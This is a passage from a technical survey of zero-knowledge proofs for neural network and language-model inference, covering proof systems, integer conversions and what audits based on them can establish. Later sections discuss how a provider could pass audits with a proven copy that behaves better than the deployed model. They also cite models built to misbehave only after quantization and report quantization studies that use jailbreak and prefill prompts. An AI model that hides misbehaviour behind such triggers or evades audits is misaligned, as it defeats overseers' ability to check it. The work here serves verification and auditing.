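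SOTERIA also includes a search over architectures. The search gives each candidate operation a score for its usefulness and multiplies it by 1 − λγ, where γ is a measured penalty for running time and communication. A 5 × 5 convolution has a penalty of 1, a 3 × 3 convolution 0.41, and max pooling 0.04. The designer sets λ. On handwritten digits, the search produced these networks:

| λ | Parameters | Accuracy |
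|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 million | 98.11% |
| 0.6 | 2.9 million | 98.83% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 million | 97.21% |
| 1 | 0.1 million | 88.92% |

A moderate penalty made the network four times smaller and slightly more accurate. The paper's comparison table lists a running time of 0.034 seconds for the largest network, a fifth of the time for the network with λ = 0.6, even though the largest network exchanges more than twice as much data. The 0.034 figure probably has a misplaced decimal point.

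This search is one of the most useful methods for designing proof-friendly networks, because only its penalties depend on garbled circuits. A designer could replace them with the measured proving time of each operation. The result would depend heavily on the proof system and on whether the weights are secret.

The accuracy of binary networks on harder images is disputed. Aggarwal and colleagues could not reproduce the accuracies reported for XONN. On CIFAR-10, they obtained 72.66% with a network for which XONN reports 81.85%. Their own ternary version reached 72.52%.

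### Binary activations with ordinary weights

With three parties, the slow operations change again. *CBNN* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) splits each number into three shares and gives each party two of them. The parties can then compute a whole matrix product mostly on their own, with each sending one message. Binary weights would save little, so CBNN keeps 32-bit weights and makes only the activations binary, with ReLU in a few places. The parties find a number's sign by jointly masking it and revealing the masked value, which avoids a bit decomposition.

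On CIFAR-10, CBNN reached 81.53% accuracy in 0.311 seconds and exchanged 8.29 megabytes. XONN's reported figures are 5.79 seconds and 2,599 megabytes. Part of the difference comes from CBNN's stronger trust assumptions, because its third party must not collude with either of the others. The network is also smaller because Dong and colleagues split each convolution into two simpler ones, which removed 82% of the parameters and lowered accuracy by two points.

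Binary activations could help a prover in two ways. First, they keep numbers short. A sum of 1,024 products of 8-bit weights and binary activations fits into 18 bits, as does the same sum with ternary weights and 8-bit activations. The next layer's inputs are again −1 or 1, so numbers don't grow from layer to layer and the prover never has to rescale. Second, they simplify max pooling. If 0 stands for −1, the largest of four values is 1 unless all four are 0, which takes three constraints to compute. With ordinary activations, max pooling would take three comparisons, each about as much work as a ReLU.

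Language models needed many activation bits in tests by Yoon and colleagues, so they are unlikely to work with binary activations without a very different training method.

### Could one network serve both privacy and proof?

Most of these systems assume that the server follows the protocol. Li, Wu and Miao say they don't protect against a malicious server, so a company could run a smaller model than promised and the client would decrypt a plausible answer. *XONN* can be adapted to withstand parties that cheat, which would protect the client during the exchange. But an auditor who took no part in the exchange would have nothing to check, and the server would still need a separate way to show that it used the promised weights.

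Proving a computation on encrypted data is the most demanding combination. The server can't supply the digits of numbers it can't see, so it has to use a polynomial network and prove the operations on the ciphertexts. In the smaller ciphertexts that Li, Wu and Miao use, two polynomials with 16,384 coefficients each hold 8,192 numbers. Rescaling one ciphertext therefore means rounding four long coefficients for every number it holds, and the proof needs range checks for all of them. A square network would be necessary here, but it would no longer be easy to prove. In pvCNN, Weng and colleagues limit the problem by running only part of the network on encrypted data.

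A company could more easily use one network for two separate services, with encrypted inference for its customers and ordinary inference with proofs for an auditor. Small networks with square activations suit both. A prover can still handle four square layers without rescaling, and under CKKS such a network would take about nine levels, counting the products with weights, which is possible without bootstrapping. The two services would occasionally disagree when the top two classes are nearly tied, because CKKS adds small errors and a proof covers exact integers.

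For language models, encryption and proofs call for different changes. BitNet's 8-bit activations suit a prover, but CKKS has no efficient way to round to whole numbers, and He and colleagues leave out the rounding. They also replace softmax, which could have stayed in a model designed for proofs. Multi-party computation is more similar to proving. It works with exact integers, and like a sum-check prover it handles linear layers quickly and slows down at each comparison. A network with fewer ReLUs, or with squares in place of some of them, would therefore be faster in both settings.

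## How far can unmodified models now be proved?

Redesigning a network for a prover makes sense only while ordinary networks take too long to prove. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best proofs of language-model inference still took thousands of times as long as running the model, which was too slow for large models. By November, FlashProve and Sable had proved models with 400 billion and 32 billion parameters, respectively, in less than 100 times the models' running time. Their developers didn't retrain the models or replace the activation functions, but they did change the arithmetic, which changed some of the models' answers.

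### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than the earlier system by Chen and colleagues. zkLLM had already reached 13 billion parameters. However, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to particular components, such as softmax.

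DeepProve can prove a language model's whole reply. The model writes one token at a time, and a proof that followed every step would grow with the square of the reply's length or have to simulate a computer's memory, so DeepProve proves that the finished text is what the model would have written. Gailly and colleagues report 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, or about 0.3 and 0.7 seconds per token. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. These rates probably depend on long texts or powerful hardware, since Yoon and colleagues needed 126 seconds for 32 tokens of GPT-2 with a modified DeepProve, or about 4 seconds per token.

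Solberg gives these times for systems that run on a single graphics processor:

| System | Model | Processor | Input | Proving time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 392 ms |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion active) | H100 | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 9 ms |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 23 ms |
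| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 24 ms |

The Sable times are measurements of all 64 layers, not extrapolations from a few. They exclude the one-time commitment to the weights and about 24 minutes of compiling on a new machine. FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 111 tokens per second, but this counts every token the model reads. By default, as Solberg explains, each proof checks only one output token, the most likely continuation of a 1,024-token text. A batch therefore checks 24 output tokens in 223 seconds. For a single request, the rate falls to 17.4 tokens per second, or 58.8 seconds for one output token. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but this check is looser than requiring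 each token to be the model's top choice. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the point where the reply stops, and any random sampling.

FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at 18.8 megabytes, and take 17 to 21 seconds to verify. Sable's are 135 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens and 346 mebibytes for 16,384, and one processor core verifies them in 19 and 40 seconds respectively.

Unlike Sable, FlashProve also hides the weights. Each Sable proof reveals 153 randomly chosen pieces of every column of encoded weights. Half of a column's pieces are enough to reconstruct it, so about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. For now, Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

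Three other projects aim to cover a wide range of model operations. *ZKTorch* supports 61 types of layer, enough for every model in the edge category of MLPerf, a standard benchmark suite. It proves whole models on a single server and is up to six times as fast as a general-purpose framework. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) translates a DeepSeek model into a provable version called ZK-DeepSeek. The system proves pieces of the computation and then proves that those proofs are valid, so the final proof is the same size however large the model is. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build proofs from reusable operators, each with its own sub-proof, and report smaller proofs and better numerical accuracy than earlier systems. These projects provide less evidence about speed than FlashProve and Sable do, because having a sub-proof for every operation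 in a model is a weaker result than a timed proof of all its layers.

Companies also publish figures that outsiders can't check. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100, with a 16,000-token sequence. The figure is plausible given Sable's 41 tokens per second at a similar length, but as of August 2026, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test.

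### Exact with respect to which model?

Solberg calls Sable's proofs bit-exact, meaning they allow no rounding differences. This requires a model that gives the same result every time, and floating-point models don't. In bf16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Processors usually keep sums in a more precise format, but the same kind of rounding still occurs in later digits. The order of additions varies with the software and with how many requests the server is handling, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change the chosen token and every token after it.

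Solberg removes the ambiguity by defining a new integer-only function. A fixed program converts the published bf16 weights into this function, which specifies every rounding step, table entry and tie-break. The proof is exact for the integer function but does not cover the original model.

The other systems also replace the model's arithmetic:

| System | Numbers | Nonlinear functions |
|---|---|---|
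| zkLLM, zkGPT | integers in a large field | approximations |
| ZKTorch | fixed-point numbers | lookup tables |
| DeepProve | integers | lookup tables |
| FlashProve | 4-bit weights, integer arithmetic | tables |
| Sable | 8-bit weights and matrix inputs, 24-bit values between layers | tables |

Sable uses power-of-two activation scales and also fixes in advance the scales for queries, keys and values, the three sets of numbers used in attention. The integer function also never samples a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely one.

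Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original and with two 8-bit formats that providers already use, on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Version | Same top token as bf16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integers (SmoothQuant) | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
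| Sable's integer function | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The integer model is nearly as capable as the original, but its top token differs at about one position in seven, so the two would often word the same answer differently. FlashProve's integer model differs from the 16-bit Llama 4 at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks, so it is hard to say how much those differences matter.

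The lookup tables don't cause Sable's higher perplexity than the original model, since computing softmax in double precision instead didn't lower it. Giving queries and keys 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the gap, but Solberg estimates that it would lengthen the proof by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

### Serving the integer model

A provider can produce a bit-exact proof only if it generated the reply with the integer model, so it must use that model for every reply that someone might later ask it to prove. With one request at a time, Solberg's engine generates 27.5 tokens per second, slightly more than a standard engine using 8-bit floating-point numbers, but the first token takes 1.24 seconds instead of 0.46. With 32 requests at once, it generates 213 tokens per second, compared with 366 for the standard engine. Better engineering might close part of that gap.

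In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to proving any substitute for the model a provider actually runs. Providers run floating-point models, and when the integer version used for the proof chooses a different token, an honest provider can't prove its own reply. The failure also leaks information, because whether a proof exists depends on hidden activations.

Song's alternative doesn't modify the served model. The provider records intermediate values during ordinary inference, and the prover later checks a random sample of the computation. Each check starts from the recorded inputs and allows only the rounding error of a single operation, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each check has at least a 50% chance of catching it, and the probability that 105 checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

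With the default settings, the threshold lets a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 6.6 times as many checks. The approach is also still slow. A proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, even with fewer checks than the strictest setting requires. So nobody has yet combined an exact proof, a large model and the floating-point arithmetic that providers use.

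### What redesign could still save

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as Solberg's engine takes to compute it. It takes about 90 times as long as a standard engine using 8-bit floating-point numbers, which is similar to FlashProve's factor of 70 to 95.

Better provers have so far sped up proving more than redesigned networks have. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, though part of that speedup comes from newer hardware and from not hiding the weights. Pruning and teleportation together cut proving time by 46% for a small image classifier. Ternary weights reduce the operations for a linear layer by a factor of only 1.2 when the input has 2,048 tokens. Such changes to the network would also speed up a faster prover, but only if they reduce the parts of proving that still take time.

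A polynomial activation would save little time in Sable. During the main stage of a 4,096-token proof, each layer takes about 900 milliseconds. The constraints and lookups for the feed-forward block, which include the activation function, take 133 milliseconds of that. Removing them all would shorten the stage by 15%, but a polynomial would remove only some, because the prover would still have to rescale. Preparing data takes twice as long as this step.

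Solberg's results for three ordinary models suggest that other design choices matter more:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Query heads per layer | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 40 | 92.5 s | 397.5 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 | 121.8 s | 668.7 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 32 | 84.7 s | 265.7 s |

Qwen3-32B has 60% more query heads, the parallel units that compute attention, than Qwen2.5-32B, and it also normalises queries and keys. Its proof takes a third longer for the shorter text and two-thirds longer for the longer one. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen3-32B, but its 4,096-token proof takes 70% as long. The attention computation doesn't shrink with the number of active parameters, and the prover must still open the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights. To make proofs for long texts faster,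 a designer would do better to start with attention than with the activation function.

Redesigning models could also improve their accuracy. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Solberg removed 53% of the perplexity gap just by choosing how to divide a scale between queries and keys, which adds nothing to the proof. Solberg only calibrated finished models, so quantization-aware training with the prover's rounding rules might remove more of the gap without changing the proving time.

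### Phones, blockchains and data centres

Redesigning the network is still the better option for proving on a phone. FlashProve needs a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 290 gigabytes in the host computer. Sable's shortest test used 37 gibibytes on the graphics processor and 101 in the host, which is also far more than any phone has. *Bionetta* can prove standard image classifiers on a phone within seconds, but only with public weights. A network with a few layers that use squaring as the activation avoids both range checks and lookup tables, and a model small enough for a phone is usually small enough to retrain.

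On a blockchain, many computers may have to check each proof, so proof size and verification time matter more than proving time. The proofs from FlashProve (18.8 megabytes) and Sable (135 mebibytes) are both too large for this use. Redesigning the network is an inefficient way to shrink them, because proof size falls much more slowly than the amount of computation. In Sable, going from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens increases the number of intermediate values more than fivefold but the proof size only 2.6-fold.

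Proving the verifier's work, as ZK-DeepSeek does, would reduce the proof size. Solberg estimates that the hashing part of this step would add about 6% to the time for a 4,096-token Sable proof. The rest of the step, including the verifier's field arithmetic, hasn't been built yet. For very small networks, a redesigned model with a direct proof may remain the simpler choice.

In data centres, the case for redesign depends on how many replies need proofs. Proving all of them would take roughly 70 to 95 times as many processors as serving the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of talks on AI verification, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. While proving still takes so many more processors than serving, even a twofold gain from redesign would help a lot.

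An auditor needs far fewer proofs. Suppose a provider answers a million requests a day and cheats on one in a thousand. If the auditor picks 5,000 replies at random after the provider has sent them, the sample will contain five false ones on average, with a less than 1% chance of containing none. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof, proving the sample would cost $320 and occupy five or six graphics processors for a day. Halving that cost would hardly justify retraining a large model, and the extra processors needed to serve the integer version to everyone would probably cost the provider much more.

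A customer who only wants to check the replies they receive may not need a proof that others can verify. *Maverick* (2026) describes a protocol in which the server does no work beyond ordinary inference. The client checks the matrix products against stored data, which take up 3.3 gigabytes for Llama 4. Redesigning the network would therefore save no proving time on the server for this use.

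## What does a proof about a modified network say about the model to be audited?

Proofs from Sable and FlashProve cover an integer model, while the model that the developer published and tested uses floating-point numbers. What an auditor learns from such a proof depends on which of these models serves the users:

| Users get answers from | The proof covers | Example | What the auditor still has to check |
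|---|---|---|---|
| a proof-friendly network | the same network | Solberg's engine, which serves Sable's integer model | that all answers come from the committed weights |
| an ordinary network | a converted copy | a provider that serves the 16-bit Llama 4 and proves the 4-bit version | that the copy behaves like the original |
| an ordinary network | the same network, as it runs | Song's sampled checks of floating-point inference | how much error the proof tolerates |

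A converted copy lets the provider leave its service unchanged and run the prover only when someone asks for a proof. But a proof about the copy establishes nothing about the original unless the auditor also knows how closely the two agree.

### Two models that agree on 99% of inputs

Suppose a bank uses one network to decide on loans and keeps a converted copy for proofs. The two make the same decision on 9,900 of 10,000 test applications. The other 100 all come from people over 75, and the original rejects all of them while the copy approves them. If an auditor asks how the bank treats older applicants, the bank can give a valid proof that the copy approves them, even though the original, which makes the actual decisions, rejects them.

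For any kind of mistake, the error rates of the original network and the modified copy can differ by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 1% of applications, and proofs show that the copy makes a mistake on 0.1%, the original makes it on at most 1.1%. That limit may be enough to check overall accuracy, but it doesn't help an auditor who is looking for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases. The two networks could also disagree on every application from a group that makes up 1% of applicants.

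The auditor also needs evidence for the 99% figure, because the proof doesn't cover the bank's own measurement. The bank could prove the original's decisions, but it made the copy to avoid that work. Instead, the auditor could collect decisions that customers received and ask the bank to prove what the copy decides on the same applications. If 3,000 randomly chosen decisions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the networks disagree on less than 0.1% of such applications. But the bank hasn't committed to the original's weights, so it could change them later.

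This comparison is harder for language models. In one test, FlashProve's copy chose a different token from the original model at 6.8% of positions. If such differences were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match completely. The auditor would have to compare something less exact, such as whether both models refuse a request.

### Measuring the fidelity of a copy

Yoon and colleagues define a copy's fidelity error as its average distance from the original:

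δ = E[d(M(x), M_Q(x))]

Here M is the original, M_Q is the copy, E is the average over a chosen kind of input x, and d is any measure of how much two outputs differ. If d is 1 for different loan decisions and 0 for equal ones, the bank's copy has a fidelity error of 0.01. This average doesn't show which applicants the disagreements affect.

For language models, Yoon and colleagues compare the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to the next token. They use three measures:

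- KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
- The share of the original's five most likely tokens that are also among the copy's top five.
- The overlap in surprising positions. Each model marks the 20% of positions where it gave the actual next token the lowest probability, and the overlap is the share of marked positions they have in common. Two unrelated models would share about 20%.

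On text from Wikipedia, the results include these:

| Model | Weights and activations | KL divergence | Top-five overlap | Overlap in surprising positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16-bit | 0.004 | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12-bit | 0.041 | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16-bit | 0.015 | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12-bit | 0.215 | 78% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 0.004 | 96% | 98% |
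| Llama-3.1-8B | 12-bit | 0.552 | 65% | 76% |

The 16-bit copies are close to their originals, but the 12-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B is noticeably different. A fully integer model might differ somewhat more, because the simulation leaves the matrix products inside attention in floating point. Each result covers only 8,192 tokens, too few to measure rare failures.

### An audit of training data

Yoon and colleagues apply their 16-bit format to an audit that could support disclosure duties under European law, including the EU AI Act. The audit uses the Min-K% test, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. A model tends to assign very low probabilities to only a few tokens in a text it was trained on. The test therefore averages the log probabilities of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If the average is above a threshold, the text was probably in the training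 data.

In the proof, the provider's secret input is the list of probabilities, stored as 16-bit integers. The prover then does the following:

1. It looks up the negative logarithm of each probability in a table.
2. It supplies the same values in sorted order and proves that the order is correct and that no value has changed.
3. It adds up the values for the least likely tokens and compares the sum with a public threshold.

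The verifier learns only the verdict. Proving the verdict takes about 3 seconds for texts of up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, a general-purpose system takes 33 seconds with fixed-point numbers and 91 seconds with floating-point numbers. These times exclude proving the model's own pass over the text, which takes much longer.

Yoon and colleagues argue that the verdict is reliable because the copy and the original agree on about 98% of the surprising positions. But they did not compare the verdicts, which can differ even if both models pick the same tokens. Suppose the test uses two tokens, to which the original assigns probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. The average logarithm is −3.91, so with a threshold of −4, the text counts as training data. If the copy assigns 0.008 instead of 0.01, the average is −4.02 and the text no longer does.

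The number format adds to this problem. The smallest probability it can store is 1/65,536 and the next is twice as large, so it is least precise for the tokens the test depends on.

How a provider makes its copy matters even more. Rounding the weights probably preserves most traces of the training data. But if the provider uses other data to train a polynomial network to imitate the original, the new network may not have been trained on the disputed text. The provider could then truthfully prove that the copy shows no sign of that text, even if the original was trained on it.

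### Does rounding change what a model refuses?

Rounding can change whether a model refuses harmful requests even if its other abilities stay the same. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by no more than two points, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 models compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods. With another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, the refusal rate never changed by more than 2.7 points, as measured by an AI judge.

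*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7% of its accuracy on medical exam questions, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%.

Some of these changes could be noise. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used 8-bit versions of three small chat models to measure how much noise to expect. These versions replied differently from the originals to most prompts, and a judge's verdict on whether the model had complied changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. But the verdict changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall compliance rates stayed about the same.

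At 4 bits, two of the three models did shift, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. In a test where Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

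Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. These shifted the models in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero, so the earlier shifts came from the specific rounding errors and not just their size. Neither the number of bits nor the loss of general ability predicted those shifts. Kaya concludes that each version has to be compared with its original.

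Individual answers can change even when the refusal rate barely does. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports a test in which Mixtral-8x7B stored its attention keys and values in 4 bits. Going by the reported percentages, the model refused 123 of 320 harmful requests, compared with 120 before. But it complied with 19 requests it had previously refused, and refused 22 it had previously complied with. Much of this may be the kind of noise Kaya measured, since 12 refusals turned into compliance even at 8 bits. Whatever the cause, an auditor who wants to know how the original model answered a particular request could get the wrong answer from a proof about the copy.

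None of these studies tested an integer model built for a prover. Sable's 8-bit weights are probably less risky than FlashProve's 4-bit ones, but both systems also round activations. Nobody seems to have published refusal tests for either system.

### How close are deployed models to provable ones?

A copy modified for proving would differ less from the original if ordinary models already used numbers that suit a prover. Increasingly, their weights are in such formats. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. According to its announcement, the developers used quantization-aware training from fine-tuning onward. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) lists the same formats for the expert layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, and 4-bit expert weights for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Expert layers hold most of the weights in such models,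 but each token uses only a few of the experts.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model whose developers used 4-bit numbers even in pretraining. They kept the last 16 layers, the attention projections and some other parts at higher precision.

These weights are floating-point numbers, but a prover can represent them exactly. In MXFP4, the format that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek use, a weight is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, and each group of 32 weights shares a scale that is a power of two. Doubling these values gives integers between -12 and 12. The prover therefore doesn't need to round the weights again, so safety tests of Kimi K3 already apply to the 4-bit weights that a proof would cover. Avoiding this rounding probably matters more than any time saved, since narrower weights hardly changed proving times in the tests by Yoon and colleagues.

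Activations are still a problem. In MXFP8, each group of 32 activations has its own scale, which depends on the input. In the common E4M3 version, an activation needs up to 19 bits as an exact integer, including the sign. The sum of 32 products with 4-bit weights then needs 28 bits, which nearly fills a 31-bit field before the prover has added any other groups. A graphics processor also rounds intermediate sums, so its result can differ from the exact one.

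The rounding can at least be made repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that produces the same bits for a token regardless of its position in a batch of requests, with little loss of speed. This gives a prover a single correct result to prove, although proving floating-point arithmetic would still be slow.

A provider may also offer several versions of one model. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra in 16-bit and 4-bit form. The 16-bit version scored 56.4% on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and the 4-bit version scored 53.9%. On GDPVal, a test of professional tasks, the 4-bit version scored higher, at 47.9% against 46.7%. An auditor would need to know which version a customer was using.

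So weights are becoming narrower in practice, although none of these models is ternary. Activation functions show no similar trend toward polynomials. DeepSeek-V4 uses SwiGLU, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a limit of 10 for it in the model's configuration. Kimi K3 uses a newer function called SiTU-GLU, for which *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives this formula:

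4 tanh(g/4) · σ(g) · 25 tanh(u/25)

Here g and u come from multiplying the layer's input by two weight matrices, and σ is the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The result stays between −100 and 100. No non-constant polynomial can stay within fixed bounds, because it grows without limit.

Capping activations may still help a prover. The prover would need two lookups per value, one each for the parts that depend on g and u, but it would know the range of the outputs in advance. In that respect, large models are becoming easier to prove with lookup tables while moving further from designs based on squaring.

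### Which audits need the exact model?

Some audits ask about a model's weights or training data, and a copy can't stand in for those. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, presented ZkAudit, a system that connects an audit to a particular training run. It has two stages:

1. The provider commits to its training data, trains the network, and proves that it carried out each training step correctly. It also commits to the final weights.
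2. An auditor sends a function of the data and weights. The provider computes it and proves that the result is correct for the same data and weights.

The function could check, for example, whether the training data contain a copyrighted picture or whether a social network's recommender hides certain posts. The provider can't use a cleaner dataset or a fairer network for the second stage, because neither would match the commitments. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit at as little as $10 for a simple recommender and $108 for an image classifier. ZkAudit trains these networks in fixed-point arithmetic, so a provider that deploys one of them runs it with the same numbers the proof uses.

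ZkAudit doesn't protect against tampering with the data before the provider commits to it. Its proofs also apply only to the committed weights. A provider could pass the audit and then serve users a different network, so it would have to prove separately that its answers come from the audited weights.

How useful a converted copy is depends on the question:

| The auditor's question | Is a proof about a converted copy enough? |
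|---|---|
| How accurate is the model on a public test set? | yes, to within the disagreement rate on that set |
| Did the promised model write this reply? | no |
| Do the training data contain this picture? | no, the data need their own commitment |
| Does the model ever help with a rare, dangerous request? | no |
| Could a small change to this input change the decision? | only with a limit on the largest possible difference between copy and original |

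*Certified but Private* addresses the last question, robustness, with a system called PANDA. In the paper's example, a hospital has trained a network to assess patients' risk from their reported symptoms. A buyer wants to know that a typing error won't change the result, but the hospital can't publish the weights because they may reveal information about patients.

PANDA proves that no change to an input within a set limit changes the network's classification. It computes the range of values each neuron can take and encloses the activation function between two straight lines over that range. If a ReLU's input lies between −2 and 4, for example, the upper line runs from 0 at −2 to 4 at 4. PANDA then combines the lines from all layers to get a lower bound on how far the predicted class's score exceeds another class's score. If the bound is positive, no allowed change can make that other class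 win.

The proof has to show that the lines enclose the activation function. For ReLU's upper line, it checks only the two ends of the range, because ReLU never rises above a line between two of its points. For sigmoid and tanh, it also checks the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. The prover keeps the search for suitable lines out of the proof, which saves much of the work.

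PANDA took about five minutes to prove robustness around one input for networks of up to 2.9 million parameters. An earlier system, FairProof, handled only about 100 parameters. PANDA's timings come from a version that doesn't yet hide the weights completely, but according to the paper, full secrecy should increase proving time only by a small factor. PANDA can also fail to certify a robust network.

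PANDA's proof covers a calculation with rounded numbers, so it doesn't guarantee that the original floating-point network is robust. In the tests, PANDA certified every case that the ordinary floating-point method certified. The two methods' results differed by at most 0.03% for ReLU networks on handwritten digits, but by 6.3% for a tanh network.

A guarantee for the original would require a limit on the rounding error. Suppose the proof shows that the predicted class leads by at least 0.3 for every allowed input. If rounding never changes a score by more than 0.1, the original's lead is at least 0.1, but if rounding can change scores by 0.2, the original might choose another class. *Certified but Private* describes a system called Azkaban that accounts for rounding this way, but its proofs take longer to produce and are much larger. For a language model with dozens of layers, such worst-case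 limits would probably be too loose to be useful.

### Should regulators require provable designs?

The case for requiring proof-friendly networks is strongest where a small network makes important decisions about individuals, as in lending or medical triage. Such a network can usually be retrained, and a proof-friendly version may lose little accuracy. If the company deploys that version, an auditor doesn't have to check that a copy matches the original. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that giving an outside auditor full access, the usual alternative, is often impractical because the company and the public may not find an auditor they both trust.

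Requiring large language models to use a design that is easier to prove could make them less capable. Researchers have tested purely polynomial activations only in small language models, and requiring them would rule out the activation functions in both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4. Serving an integer model to everyone could also reduce speed, since Solberg's engine handled many simultaneous requests much more slowly than a standard one.

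A rule that accepted proofs about converted copies would be easier to comply with, but it would give companies a reason to make the copy behave better than the original. Kaya cites earlier work in which researchers built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave after quantization. Similar methods might produce a model that behaves well only after conversion.

A regulator could require that the proof cover the same network that serves users, rather than prescribe a type of network. Provers can now handle some large models with their usual activation functions, so this would be feasible for occasional checks if the company serves the integer version. The company could then decide whether redesigning its network would cost less than buying more processors for the prover.
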